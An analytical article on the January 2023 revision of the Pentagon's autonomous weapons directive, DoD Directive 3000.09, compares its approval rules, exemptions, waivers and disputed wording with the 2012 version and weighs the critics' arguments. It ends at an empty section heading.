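# Kathleen Hicks and the January 2023 revision of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive

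## The 2012 directive and why it was reissued

On 25 January 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed a new version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems". The directive sets the American military's rules for developing, approving and using weapons that can pick out and attack targets on their own. The new version took effect the same day and replaced one dated 21 November 2012. It was the first major update since then, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

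US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes, so the conditions a weapons program must meet matter a good deal. The directive contains the main conditions specific to autonomy. The department presented the revision as modest, and *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quoted an official who called it "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a ban on such weapons, judged the new text inadequate. Testing the official description requires knowing what the rules were before and how people inside and outside the Pentagon had understood them.

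### What a directive is and who signs it

A directive is internal policy that binds only the armed services, the military commands and the agencies of the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* noted that the 2012 directive did not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which had its own role in drone strikes. A directive is also not a law, so the Pentagon's leaders can change it on their own authority, as Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019) observed.

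The department's rules on such documents explain why the Deputy Secretary, its second-ranking civilian, signed the directive. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Directives Program* (2012), the officials who head the department's main branches make policy for their own fields in lower-ranking papers called instructions, while proposals for directives go to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary. Under the department's later *DoD Issuances Program* (2016), the Deputy Secretary also settles disagreements between offices over a draft when mediation has failed. Ashton Carter was Deputy Secretary in November 2012 and signed the original directive, and Hicks held the same post ten years later.

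### Autonomous, supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

Both versions of the directive classify a weapon by what its operator does. How advanced the technology is makes no difference.

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. One example is the Israeli Harpy drone, which Gregory Allen described in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published in 2022 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. In its autonomous mode, the Harpy circles over an area for up to nine hours until it detects radio emissions that match its stored library of enemy radars, then homes in on the source and attacks without anyone approving the particular target. Allen chose this old weapon to show that ordinary software can do this without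 machine learning.

Some autonomous weapons have an operator who watches and can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. The 2012 directive called these weapons "human-supervised", and the 2023 version calls them "operator-supervised". The Navy's Aegis system, which defends warships against air attack, can work this way. Normally a sailor presses the button to fire, but the crew can set Aegis to launch interceptors by itself when missiles arrive faster than people can respond.

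A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A "fire and forget" missile is semi-autonomous because a person chooses the target and the missile steers itself to it. A semi-autonomous system may also find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot, as long as the operator chooses what to attack. A weapon that is autonomous only in its navigation, such as a hypersonic missile that adjusts its own flight path, is not autonomous under the directive's definition.

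Journalists and officials often call semi-autonomous weapons "human in the loop", supervised ones "human on the loop" and the rest "human out of the loop". The phrase "human in the loop" later caused much of the confusion about the directive.

The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons has been open to criticism from the start. In *US killer robot policy*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Mark Gubrud argued that a weapon able to find, identify and prioritize targets would need only a trivial modification to attack them without its operator. The 2012 version offered a partial answer by forbidding commanders to use or modify a weapon outside its permitted class without specific approval. But that rule restrained people, and Gubrud's objection concerned what the machine would already be capable of.

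### The rules of 2012

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) began its policy section by requiring that all the weapons it covered, including semi-autonomous ones, be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It did not define "appropriate". A US government paper of August 2018 called the word flexible, because the right level could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

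The Congressional Research Service interprets human judgment in this sense as involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which does not require manual control of it. Gubrud read the words in much the same way but objected that the appropriate level might be a decision to send a robot on a mission and let it choose its targets. Human Rights Watch asked whether one operator supervising a dozen weapons would meet the standard, and the 2012 text gave no way to tell.

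The 2012 directive required developers to test hardware and software under realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt. A weapon had to complete an engagement within the time its commander intended or, failing that, break off or seek further input from the operator. Trained operators had to be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off. If engineers changed the system after initial operational testing, they had to test again to make sure critical safety features still worked. The directive did not apply to cyber operations, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions or mines.

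Three classes of weapon could then go through the Pentagon's ordinary acquisition process:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, using lethal or non-lethal force. If the weapon was on an unmanned platform and lost communications, it must not go on to select new targets for itself.
- Human-supervised autonomous weapons defending a manned installation or a manned platform against attacks too fast or too numerous for a human response. These could not select humans as targets.
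- Autonomous weapons applying non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic jamming, against materiel targets, meaning equipment as opposed to people.

Anything else needed senior review. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all had to approve the weapon before formal development, the stage after early research and prototyping. They had to approve it again before fielding, which means placing it in operational use. The directive listed five requirements for the first approval and six for the second, including adequate testing, safeguards against loss of control and a legal review. In cases of "urgent military operational need", they could ask the Deputy Secretary to waive all of this except the legal review.

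A missile sent to search a wide area for tanks and destroy any it found would probably have needed this approval. According to ICRAC, Lockheed Martin worked on small missiles of this kind for the Air Force and the Army in the mid-2000s, before the programs ended amid legal, ethical and technical questions. Gubrud was not certain that the 2012 definitions settled whether such missiles would need approval.

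Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, compared review by senior officials to a stop sign. "It's not a red light," he told Breaking Defense. A program had to stop for the review but could continue if the officials approved it.

### Two opposite misreadings

Some senior officers believed that Pentagon policy prohibited weapons from attacking without human approval. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's office for countering small drones, said that existing policy gave the military no authority to take the human out of the loop, and that someone had to authorize each engagement. "He is simply wrong," Allen wrote in the CSIS commentary. In April 2021 General Mike Murray, who commanded Army Futures Command, said that current policy required a human in the decision to use lethal force against another human. No such requirement existed,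 and a Pentagon spokesperson, Elissa Smith, had already corrected a reporter on the same point in 2019, explaining that the directive did not use the phrase "human in the loop".

Pelini's office worked on defenses against drones, and Allen pointed out that the policy expressly exempted autonomy for that purpose from senior review. An officer who mistakenly thought the Pentagon had banned a technology would have had little reason to propose it, even where he could have used the ordinary process.

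Human Rights Watch made nearly the opposite mistake, treating the text as a temporary ban and giving it a qualified welcome. Its 2013 review, written with a Harvard Law School clinic, described the directive as "in effect a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons with the possibility for certain waivers". The review argued that the ordinary rules allowed fully autonomous weapons to use only non-lethal force, that senior review was an exception to this prohibition, and that the whole arrangement would lapse within ten years. Like Pelini, but from the opposite position, the group also read the text as setting a basic requirement for a human "in the loop" when lethal force was at stake.

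Lauren Kahn, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, rejected the view that the directive was a moratorium. In *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2023), she pointed out that every Pentagon directive expires after ten years, so the expiry date did not indicate a pause. A department spokesman had told Gubrud the same thing years earlier, adding that the policy was "not a moratorium on anything".

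The text of the 2012 directive mostly supports Kahn. Senior review was a route to approval, with written criteria, and nothing in it required the three officials to refuse. But she goes too far when she writes that the policy placed no restrictions on development or use. Under the department's own rules, a lethal autonomous weapon outside the exempt classes could not enter formal development until three of the department's most senior officials had agreed or the Deputy Secretary had waived the requirement. Kahn herself reports that some leaders in the department treated the review as a bureaucratic barricade.

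### No reviews in ten years

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive was issued, Smith said in a statement to Breaking Defense that no weapon had so far "been required to undergo the Senior Review". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2019), published the same month, explained that the United States was not developing lethal autonomous weapons.

Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) noted that Smith's wording left open the possibility that a program had met the conditions for review and then received a waiver. Michael Horowitz, director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, had partly addressed this in 2022, when he confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the process, as reported in FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Kahn's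 *A Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical for U.S. Global Leadership*, written the same year, likewise found that nobody had developed or proposed a system that fell under it.

That no one had attempted the review is weak evidence of its rigor, though Allen took it as perhaps the strongest proof. The services may not have wanted such weapons, the technology may not have been ready, or program managers may have shared Pelini's belief that the answer was no. Scharre, who had more reason than most to defend the 2012 version, conceded to Breaking Defense that it had not explained how to start a review or whom to approach.

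### Why the revision came when it did

The directive was reissued when it was mainly because of a departmental deadline. Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and that "the release here was driven by the timelines of DoD bureaucracy".

The ten-year limit on Pentagon directives dates from a Deputy Secretary's memorandum of March 2012. By that September the Department of Defense had written it into its general instructions, under which new directives would expire ten years after publication unless an official approved an extension. Carter's directive appeared two months later with its expiry date, 21 November 2022, printed in it. In May 2017 the department made what it described as administrative changes, updating titles and references and removing the printed expiry date. Its general rules still provided for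 cancellation on the tenth anniversary of original publication. Hicks signed the new version about nine weeks after that anniversary. The old version seems to have stayed in force until then, since the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) cancels it by name.

The deadline alone does not explain the rewrite. By 2022 the original directive was hard to follow literally because one of its three approving offices no longer existed. The post of Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics had ended in 2018, when its work was divided between two new under secretaries, one for research and engineering and one for acquisition and sustainment. By 2019 the Congressional Research Service was already describing the third approval as coming from "either" successor. The 2023 version assigns each of them a stage of the review, among several other changes to the approval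 rules.

Carter's 2012 directive also predated nearly all of the Pentagon's policy on artificial intelligence. Since then the department had created a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, adopted its five AI Ethical Principles in February 2020 and set up the office of a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. The revision was also meant to clear up confusion about the directive. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that one aim was a common understanding, inside and outside the Pentagon, of what it meant.

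### What Hicks did and what her staff did

On 26 May 2021, before she signed the directive, Hicks sent the department's senior leaders a memorandum on carrying out "responsible artificial intelligence" (Department of Defense, 2021). She called on them to build the ethical principles into how the department sets requirements for AI and buys it, according to Perkins Coie's summary for contractors, *DoD Policy Calls for "Responsible AI" in Defense Procurements of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The memorandum also added to the unclear terminology that the revision had to deal with. Allen noticed that Hicks had applied the principles to "AI-enabled autonomous systems", a term that no Pentagon policy defined.

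The Responsible AI Working Council, a staff body, then prepared the Department of Defense's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022) under her memorandum. The 2023 directive requires AI in weapons to conform to both that strategy and the ethical principles. This is the clearest link between one of Hicks's earlier decisions and the directive she signed.

Hicks's documented role in the directive was to approve it and to provide a written statement for the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. She cited "dramatic advances in technology" and said the update would help keep the United States a leader in safety as well as in new weapons. The directive lists the Office of the Under Secretary for Policy as its originating office. Allen identified Horowitz as the official responsible for shepherding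 the policy, and Horowitz explained it to the press. Under the department's procedures, disputes between offices over the draft could have reached Hicks, but neither her statement nor Horowitz's public remarks attribute any particular clause to her.

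## What the 2023 text changed in the approval of weapons

The directive that Hicks signed kept the two-stage senior review of the 2012 version, but it changed some of the approvers, required them to verify more, exempted more weapons and made a waiver easier to request. According to Breaking Defense (2023), Horowitz said that the directive "doesn't change the approval requirements", which is true of the two stages but not of these changes. The 2023 rules remained in force until at least June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update.

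### Who approves and what they verify

The Department of Defense's 2023 text divides the abolished acquisition post's role in the approval of weapons between its two successor posts, and replaces the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff with the Vice Chairman. The table compares the 2023 rules with those of the 2012 text.

| Rule | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics; Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
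| Approvers before fielding | The same three | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Requirements to verify | Five, then six | Seven at each stage |
| Modified weapons | No specific rule on repeat reviews | New review after substantial changes |
| Who may request a waiver | The three approvers | Any one of four officials |
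| Legal review under a waiver | Still required | No exception in the waiver clause, but a separate duty remains |

Scharre (2023) compared the versions line by line in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* and found the essence of the review process largely unchanged. One of his comments lists the Vice Chairman among the 2012 approvers, but the 2012 text names the Chairman, as does his comment on waivers.

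Before formal development, the three officials now have to verify seven things. The design must let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment in the weapon's planned use. The weapon must complete engagements within the time and area its commander intends, or else break off or get further input from the operator. Its design and planned use must account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The design must minimize failures. The program needs plans for realistic testing and, if the weapon uses AI, for following the AI Ethical Principles. Finally, lawyers must have completed a preliminary review.

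Before the military fields a weapon, the officials check, among other things, that the program has shown that trained operators can exercise human judgment with it and that lawyers have completed the full legal review. The 2023 text adds two technical requirements at this stage. Someone must monitor the weapon's data and surroundings for changes that could cause failures, and tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behavior.

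The 2023 text also requires engagements to be limited in area, whereas the 2012 text limited them only in time. Scharre concluded that the department can no longer field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". That is correct, but the commander decides those limits, and the directive sets no maximum area.

In CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), a public conversation with Allen, Horowitz called obtaining the approvals "a huge bureaucratic lift". In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), written after he had left the Pentagon, he described the review as "a simple checklist, based on rules that already exist". The two descriptions are compatible. Most of the requirements restate what any weapons program should do anyway, but a program has to satisfy three of the department's most senior officials twice.

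The approval requirements do not apply to research, prototyping or experiments. Unlike the 2012 text, the 2023 text defines fielding, and its definition covers operational use of a weapon, however it was acquired. A prototype that a unit takes into combat therefore counts as fielded.

### What the AI Ethical Principles add

Two of the new requirements concern AI. Before formal development, a program must have plans to follow the AI Ethical Principles and the 2022 responsible AI strategy. Before fielding, officials must verify that the weapon's use of AI will be consistent with both. Principles such as "equitable" are hard to test, so the directive requires the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to write "concrete, testable requirements". How far the principles constrain a program depends largely on those testable requirements,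 which are not in the directive.

Two of the principles have a fairly clear engineering meaning. The "traceable" principle requires the relevant staff to understand the technology and be able to audit its methods, data sources and documentation. The "governable" principle requires engineers to make it possible to detect unintended behavior and to disengage or deactivate a system that shows it. A separate clause on auditable and explainable technology applies to every weapon under the directive, whether or not it uses AI. Scharre linked that clause to the rise of deep learning since 2012, a kind of AI whose results people often cannot explain.

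It is unclear how the "governable" principle applies to one of Horowitz's examples. He imagined an air-to-air missile that finds its target with a computer vision algorithm in a place where communications do not work, so nobody could overrule it after launch. Horowitz argued that the commander who authorized force and the operator who launched the missile would have supplied the human judgment. But the ability to deactivate, which the principle requires, would then have to mean something other than recalling a missile in flight. It might mean that the missile breaks off by itself, or that commanders stop using missiles of that type. The directive does not specify which would be enough.

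The principles apply only to systems that use AI. A weapon with ordinary software, like the Harpy, could need senior review without having to meet either AI requirement. The directive's glossary does not define AI, so managers of weapons programs that use older kinds of software have some room to argue that the principles do not apply.

### The Working Group

The directive also created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to support the reviews. The Under Secretary for Policy assigns its chair. Besides that office, its members represent:

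- the Under Secretaries for Acquisition and Sustainment and for Research and Engineering
- the General Counsel
- the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer
- the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation
- four offices of the Joint Staff, including the Chairman's legal counsel.

All members must be federal employees or active-duty service members. The Army, Navy and Air Force, which would submit weapons for review, have no seats of their own.

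The group has no vote, and Horowitz told DefenseScoop and other outlets that its task was to "put the paper package together" for the officials who decide. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, thought the group was useful but told Breaking Defense that much would depend on who sat on it and how the department used it.

The armed services can also ask the group whether a weapon needs senior review, but they do not have to, so a program manager who feels sure of an exemption can proceed without its advice. However, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment must ensure that acquisition guidance requires programs to document any finding that a weapon is exempt. Scharre compared this to adding a box for programs to check, which the acquisition process had lacked.

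### Modified weapons and weapons with several modes

The 2023 text specifies when a modified weapon needs another senior review, which the 2012 text did not. A new version of an approved weapon needs fresh approval at both stages if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval. An older weapon modified to become autonomous also needs review, unless an exemption applies. Human Rights Watch thought these rules could address a criticism of early armed drones, which had escaped proper review because the military first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance.

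The threshold is hard to apply to software updates. The directive calls for engineers to be able to reprogram these weapons quickly, so frequent updates are likely, and only some will change the algorithms "substantially". The directive does not quantify that word or name an official to interpret it.

A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes now counts as autonomous for review. The exemptions for defensive weapons still apply to weapons with several modes, including Aegis and the Army's Patriot air defense system, which Scharre mentioned as examples. His reading that any weapon with an autonomous mode must go through senior review is therefore too broad.

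The rule also depends on what the weapon's users intend. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves, though their operators reportedly still make the final decision to attack. Under the 2023 text, a weapon is exempt from review as semi-autonomous if it has no mode "intended" for autonomous use, even if its software could do more. Gubrud's old objection that such a weapon needs only a trivial change to attack by itself therefore still applies.

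### Wider exemptions for defensive weapons

Purely semi-autonomous weapons remain exempt from senior review, as do autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the review as covering some semi-autonomous systems, but this description fits the 2012 text better than the 2023 one. The larger changes concern weapons used for defense.

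In 2012 the exemption covered supervised weapons defending a manned installation, or defending a manned platform from on board. The text implied, without quite stating it, that the weapon and its crew had to be together, though Scharre, who led the drafting, read it as a requirement. The 2023 version adds "networked defense", in which operators can supervise a weapon at another location over a network. Scharre pointed out that these remote operators can't shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand, as people beside it could.

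Breaking Defense reported that under the new rule a weapon could still fire if the network failed and no supervisor was on site. That might save lives if an enemy jammed the network before a missile attack, but it might also cause deaths. The article cited Patriot launchers that had fired in error in 2003.

The directive's definitions make this reading doubtful. The exemption covers only operator-supervised weapons, which by definition must let operators step in even when the weapon system fails, and "failure" is defined to include jamming and degraded communications. A battery that went on choosing targets after losing its only link to an operator would not seem to meet that standard, and would need senior review. Still, the directive has no explicit rule on what such a weapon must do when the link drops, so a developer could argue that backup links were enough.

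A new exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in operational use. Scharre noticed that, unlike the exemption for defending crewed sites and platforms, it doesn't require the weapon to be for local defense against attacks that are time-critical or too numerous to handle. "The word 'defending' is doing a ton of work," Kallenborn told Breaking Defense. He argued that if a robot dog called Spot carried supplies, the military could, without senior review, give it an autonomous cannon to protect itself, and it could then fight a tank formation it wandered near.

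The exemption requires supervision, so a robot dog that had lost contact with its operator would be hard to fit within it, because nobody could stop the robot. With a working link, the operator needs only the ability to intervene, and the robot could open fire without the operator's approval. The directive also does not distinguish between firing at a tank that is aiming at the robot, which clearly counts as defense, and attacking tanks because they might become a threat later, which probably should not. Kallenborn's objection is a good one, and the missing condition about time-critical and saturation attacks would have addressed much of it.

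Both exemptions cover only materiel targets, whereas the 2012 text allowed any target except humans. Scharre considered the substance unchanged, reading the directive as letting a defensive weapon attack vehicles and aircraft but not people as such. Breaking Defense pointed out that enemy tanks usually have people inside. Human Rights Watch objected that the directive distinguishes equipment from people mainly by loosening the rules for attacks on equipment. Officials can still approve weapons that target people.

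Horowitz defended the exemptions by arguing that existing procedures already ensure the safety of defensive systems, some of which are decades old. He cited the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun with an automatic mode that the Navy has deployed on ships since 1980. It has recently protected ships in the Red Sea against Houthi missiles. But those ships have crews on board, so the gun's record supports the 2012 exemption better than it supports exempting weapons supervised from a distance or mounted on robots.

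### When a drone loses contact

The 2023 version omits the 2012 rule that barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting new targets after losing communications. The Department of Defense's 2017 administrative changes had left that rule in place.

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon now excludes much of what the 2012 rule on lost contact prohibited. A drone designed to pick new targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode, so it cannot use the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. Commanders also may not use a weapon outside its exempt class without specific approval. For a drone designed this way, the result is much the same as in 2012, when breaking the rule would also have led to senior review.

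For accidental behavior, the 2023 text gives engineers a less exact instruction than the old rule, which set a specific design requirement for lost contact. Under the 2023 text, a drone that wrongly chose a new target after losing contact would have suffered a failure, and the general duty is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures to "acceptable levels". Lost contact is common in current warfare. Just Security reports that in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, operators selected the final targets, but the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal.

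### Two weapons on the flow chart

The 2023 directive includes a new flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. A weapon goes to ordinary acquisition if any of these descriptions fits it:

- An earlier senior approval already covers it, or its users intend to operate it only as a semi-autonomous weapon.
- It is operator-supervised and defends crewed platforms or installations with personnel against time-critical or saturation attacks on materiel targets alone.
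- It is operator-supervised and defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again engaging only materiel targets.
- It applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets.

If none fits, the weapon needs review. Should the officials refuse approval, the chart ends with an instruction not to develop or field it.

A new missile-defense battery might protect an air base while its operator sits in a command post many miles away. Its automatic mode makes it more than semi-autonomous. Under the 2023 text, it still qualifies for ordinary acquisition because it defends an installation with personnel, as long as it engages only incoming missiles and similar targets and the operator can stop it. Under the 2012 text, as Scharre reads it, the battery would have needed senior review because of its distance from the operator.

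A loitering munition is a drone that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. If its operator sends it to destroy any tank of a given model, the 2023 text classifies it as autonomous. Selecting a "specific target group" would make the weapon semi-autonomous, but the text requires a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than a type of target, however narrow. Because the munition uses lethal force and is not used for defense, it needs approval before formal development and again before fielding.

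The 2012 version used the term "specific target group" without defining it, which left room for doubt about the wide-area missiles that Gubrud had discussed. Scharre called the new definition the most significant clarification in the directive.

Some cases remain hard to classify. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. The operator chose a discrete group, but drones that cannot tell those tanks from others of the same model would in effect be attacking a type of tank. The case for calling the weapon semi-autonomous would be much stronger if sensors had tracked the original tanks throughout. The directive does not limit how long before the attack the operator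 may choose the targets or how far apart a group may spread.

### Waivers

The flow chart has no box for a waiver, but the Deputy Secretary can still grant one. The 2012 clause listed the three approving officials, joined by "and", as able to request it, while the 2023 clause lists four, joined by "or", so any one of them can ask. An official who expects a colleague to refuse approval could go straight to the Deputy Secretary. The grounds also changed slightly, from "urgent military operational need" to "urgent military need".

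The 2012 waiver clause expressly excluded the legal review. The 2023 clause has no such exception and covers all the requirements of the senior review, including its two legal checks. Weapons still need a legal review, because paragraph 2.9.c separately requires the armed services and defense agencies to ensure legal reviews of the weapons they intend to acquire or modify, and the waiver clause does not extend to that paragraph. But a waiver can now remove the duty of three senior officials to verify, at each stage, that lawyers have done this work in coordination with the General Counsel.

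After a waiver, the services would also still have to follow the rules on testing, human judgment and the AI Ethical Principles, because those rules appear elsewhere in the directive. But the senior officials would no longer have to check that the services had followed them, and Scharre called the waiver clause an escape from the approval process.

In its review of the 2023 text, Human Rights Watch counted waivers among the directive's significant loopholes and urged the department to limit their use and make its reviews transparent. The criticism is reasonable, since the directive does not define "urgent", set a time limit on a waiver or require anyone to disclose it. A legislative measure summarized by the Emerging Technology Observatory provides for the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver, with the reasons for it, a description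 of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The notice may include a classified annex.

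## Whether the revision clarified or loosened the rules

In January 2023 Pentagon officials said they had only clarified the rules, while arms control advocates thought some of the new wording weakened them. The wider exemptions for defensive weapons did loosen the rules. Of five wording changes that critics questioned, two made the text somewhat weaker and three made little difference.

### The official account

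In her statement of 25 January 2023, Hicks said the Department of Defense was committed to developing and using all its weapons "in a responsible and lawful manner". The department presented the update as a sign that it wanted to be a "transparent global leader" in military AI policy. According to Garamone, the department's leaders still considered the 2012 directive fundamentally sound and thought it needed only some tweaks.

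Horowitz gave reporters much the same account, attributing the timing to the ten-year deadline and calling the revision "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense reported. He said that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and stressed that it does not cover early research. This excluded the most advanced autonomous programs of the time, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's Sea Hunter ship, which Breaking Defense described as still experimental. When DefenseScoop asked about cyber weapons, Horowitz said that other policies governed them and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive.

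Kahn made a fuller case for the revision. She argued that greater clarity was itself an improvement, because the old directive's vagueness had "cast a shadow over the development of emerging technologies". She thought the new text showed more plainly which weapons needed extra scrutiny and, unlike the 2012 text, separated AI from autonomy. Though she did not dwell on it, her argument implies that if vagueness had discouraged officers from proposing autonomous weapons, removing it should lead to more proposals.

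### Five disputed changes of wording

Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School reviewed the new text together. An unnamed Pentagon official had answered questions from civil society groups on a conference call on 30 January 2023, and his replies are public because Human Rights Watch took notes.

| 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|
| "loss of control of the system" | "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system", in some places |
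| Testing and training "will ensure" that weapons work properly | They "will provide sufficient confidence" that weapons do |
| An unintended engagement is force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that nobody meant to target | It is force "against" them |
| "shall" | "will" |
| "human operator" | "operator" |

The 2012 version used the phrase "loss of control" eleven times, mostly for a danger that designers and testers had to guard against, along with unintended engagements. The 2023 version never uses it. Human Rights Watch linked the deletion to repeated American objections to the word "control" in international talks. The group considers "control" the right word because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to stop a weapon from doing harm. The official said the department had removed the phrase "for technical accuracy", after people asked what control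 meant and how it differed from judgment.

The objection is partly right. Three of the eleven mentions concerned loss of control to unauthorized parties, such as hackers. The new text covers that danger at least as well, because it requires protection against any interference by such parties, even if they don't take over the weapon. But the other eight mentions did not specify what caused the loss of control, so they could also apply to a weapon that stopped responding to its own crew's commands.

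For that case the 2023 version relies on more general rules. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off, and designers must minimize failures. But the glossary now defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels, so the duty would hardly apply to a drone that failed by no longer responding to its crew and flying away without attacking anything. The official's explanation is also incomplete, since the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still requires "operator control" over the choice of targets.

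Human Rights Watch called the phrase "sufficient confidence" weaker than "ensure" and noted that it appears six times in the new directive and nowhere in the old one. Scharre, who generally favors the revision, also called it "a softer requirement". The text mostly supports them. The section on testing still begins with the aim "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, but the directive now uses the weaker phrase for several specific duties, including those of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation.

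The change is defensible because testers can try a weapon in only some of the situations it will meet, so they cannot guarantee how its software will behave in all of them. But someone then has to decide how much confidence is enough, and the directive itself sets no threshold. It tasks the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering with overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", which Scharre expected to help settle how safe an autonomous weapon must be.

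The revision added a sentence to the definition of failure specifying that minimizing failures does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Human Rights Watch replied that never engaging might be the right answer for a weapon that targets people or operates without meaningful human control.

*Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2023 paper in the Brazilian *CEBRI-Journal*, was more favorable. It argued that the law of war generally excuses honest and reasonable accidents, so a rule that keeps accidents to acceptable levels demands more than the law does. That would be more convincing if the directive specified what level is acceptable. The 2012 version required designers to minimize failures without mentioning an acceptable level, which seems stricter.

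**Unintended engagement.** Preventing unintended engagements is the directive's stated purpose, so a narrower definition would weaken many of its rules. Human Rights Watch concluded that the new definition covered attacks on the wrong target but no longer covered other unintended harm, such as damage to civilian infrastructure that later hurts civilians. The official said the department had meant to broaden the definition to include anything a weapon targeted by mistake.

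Human Rights Watch's quotations omit the definition's last clause, which is the same in both versions. That clause includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage" beyond those consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. The definition therefore still covers excessive harm to bystanders, and the objection mostly fails.

The new definition is broader in two respects, as the official claimed. A shot at the wrong truck now counts even if it misses, and so does an attack that the operator wanted but the commander did not. Neither version makes clear whether collateral damage includes indirect harm, such as deaths in a hospital after a strike cuts off its electricity, so it was already unclear whether the 2012 text covered Human Rights Watch's example.

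The revision changed "shall" to "will". Human Rights Watch pointed out that "shall" indicates a legal obligation, whereas "will" suggests that something is certain to happen. A Pentagon official said the change was not intentional and followed the department's style guide, which tells writers not to use "shall".

The evidence supports him. The Department of Defense's *General changes to all standards*, archived in September 2012, already prescribed "must" and "will" for required actions. The 2012 directive, published two months later, mixed "shall" and "will". For example, designers "shall" allow for human judgment, but weapons "will" go through rigorous testing, and the testing was just as binding. The 2023 version uses "must" for the most important requirement, that officials approve weapons that need senior review.

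The 2023 revision removed the word "human" before "operator". Human Rights Watch noted the change without alarm, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as "a person". Scharre joked that there was no need to worry about "bots controlling bots".

The *CEBRI-Journal* paper disagreed with him, arguing that in American law a "person" can be a corporation, and that a corporation can make decisions through AI. A human might then switch on a company's software, which would activate the weapon. The paper also cited draft articles on autonomous weapons that the United States and five allies submitted to the international talks in March 2023. The drafts use the new definition but elsewhere refer to "human operators", which the paper took as a hint that other operators might not be human.

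If software counted as an operator, a weapon whose software chose the targets would still be classed as semi-autonomous and would not need senior review.

But other parts of the directive rule this reading out fairly clearly. The armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and neither a company nor a computer program can exercise human judgment. The Department of Defense had also defined an operator as a person in 2012, so the word "human" was probably redundant then. Scharre's reading is better, although keeping "human" would have avoided the argument.

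### What the critics credited

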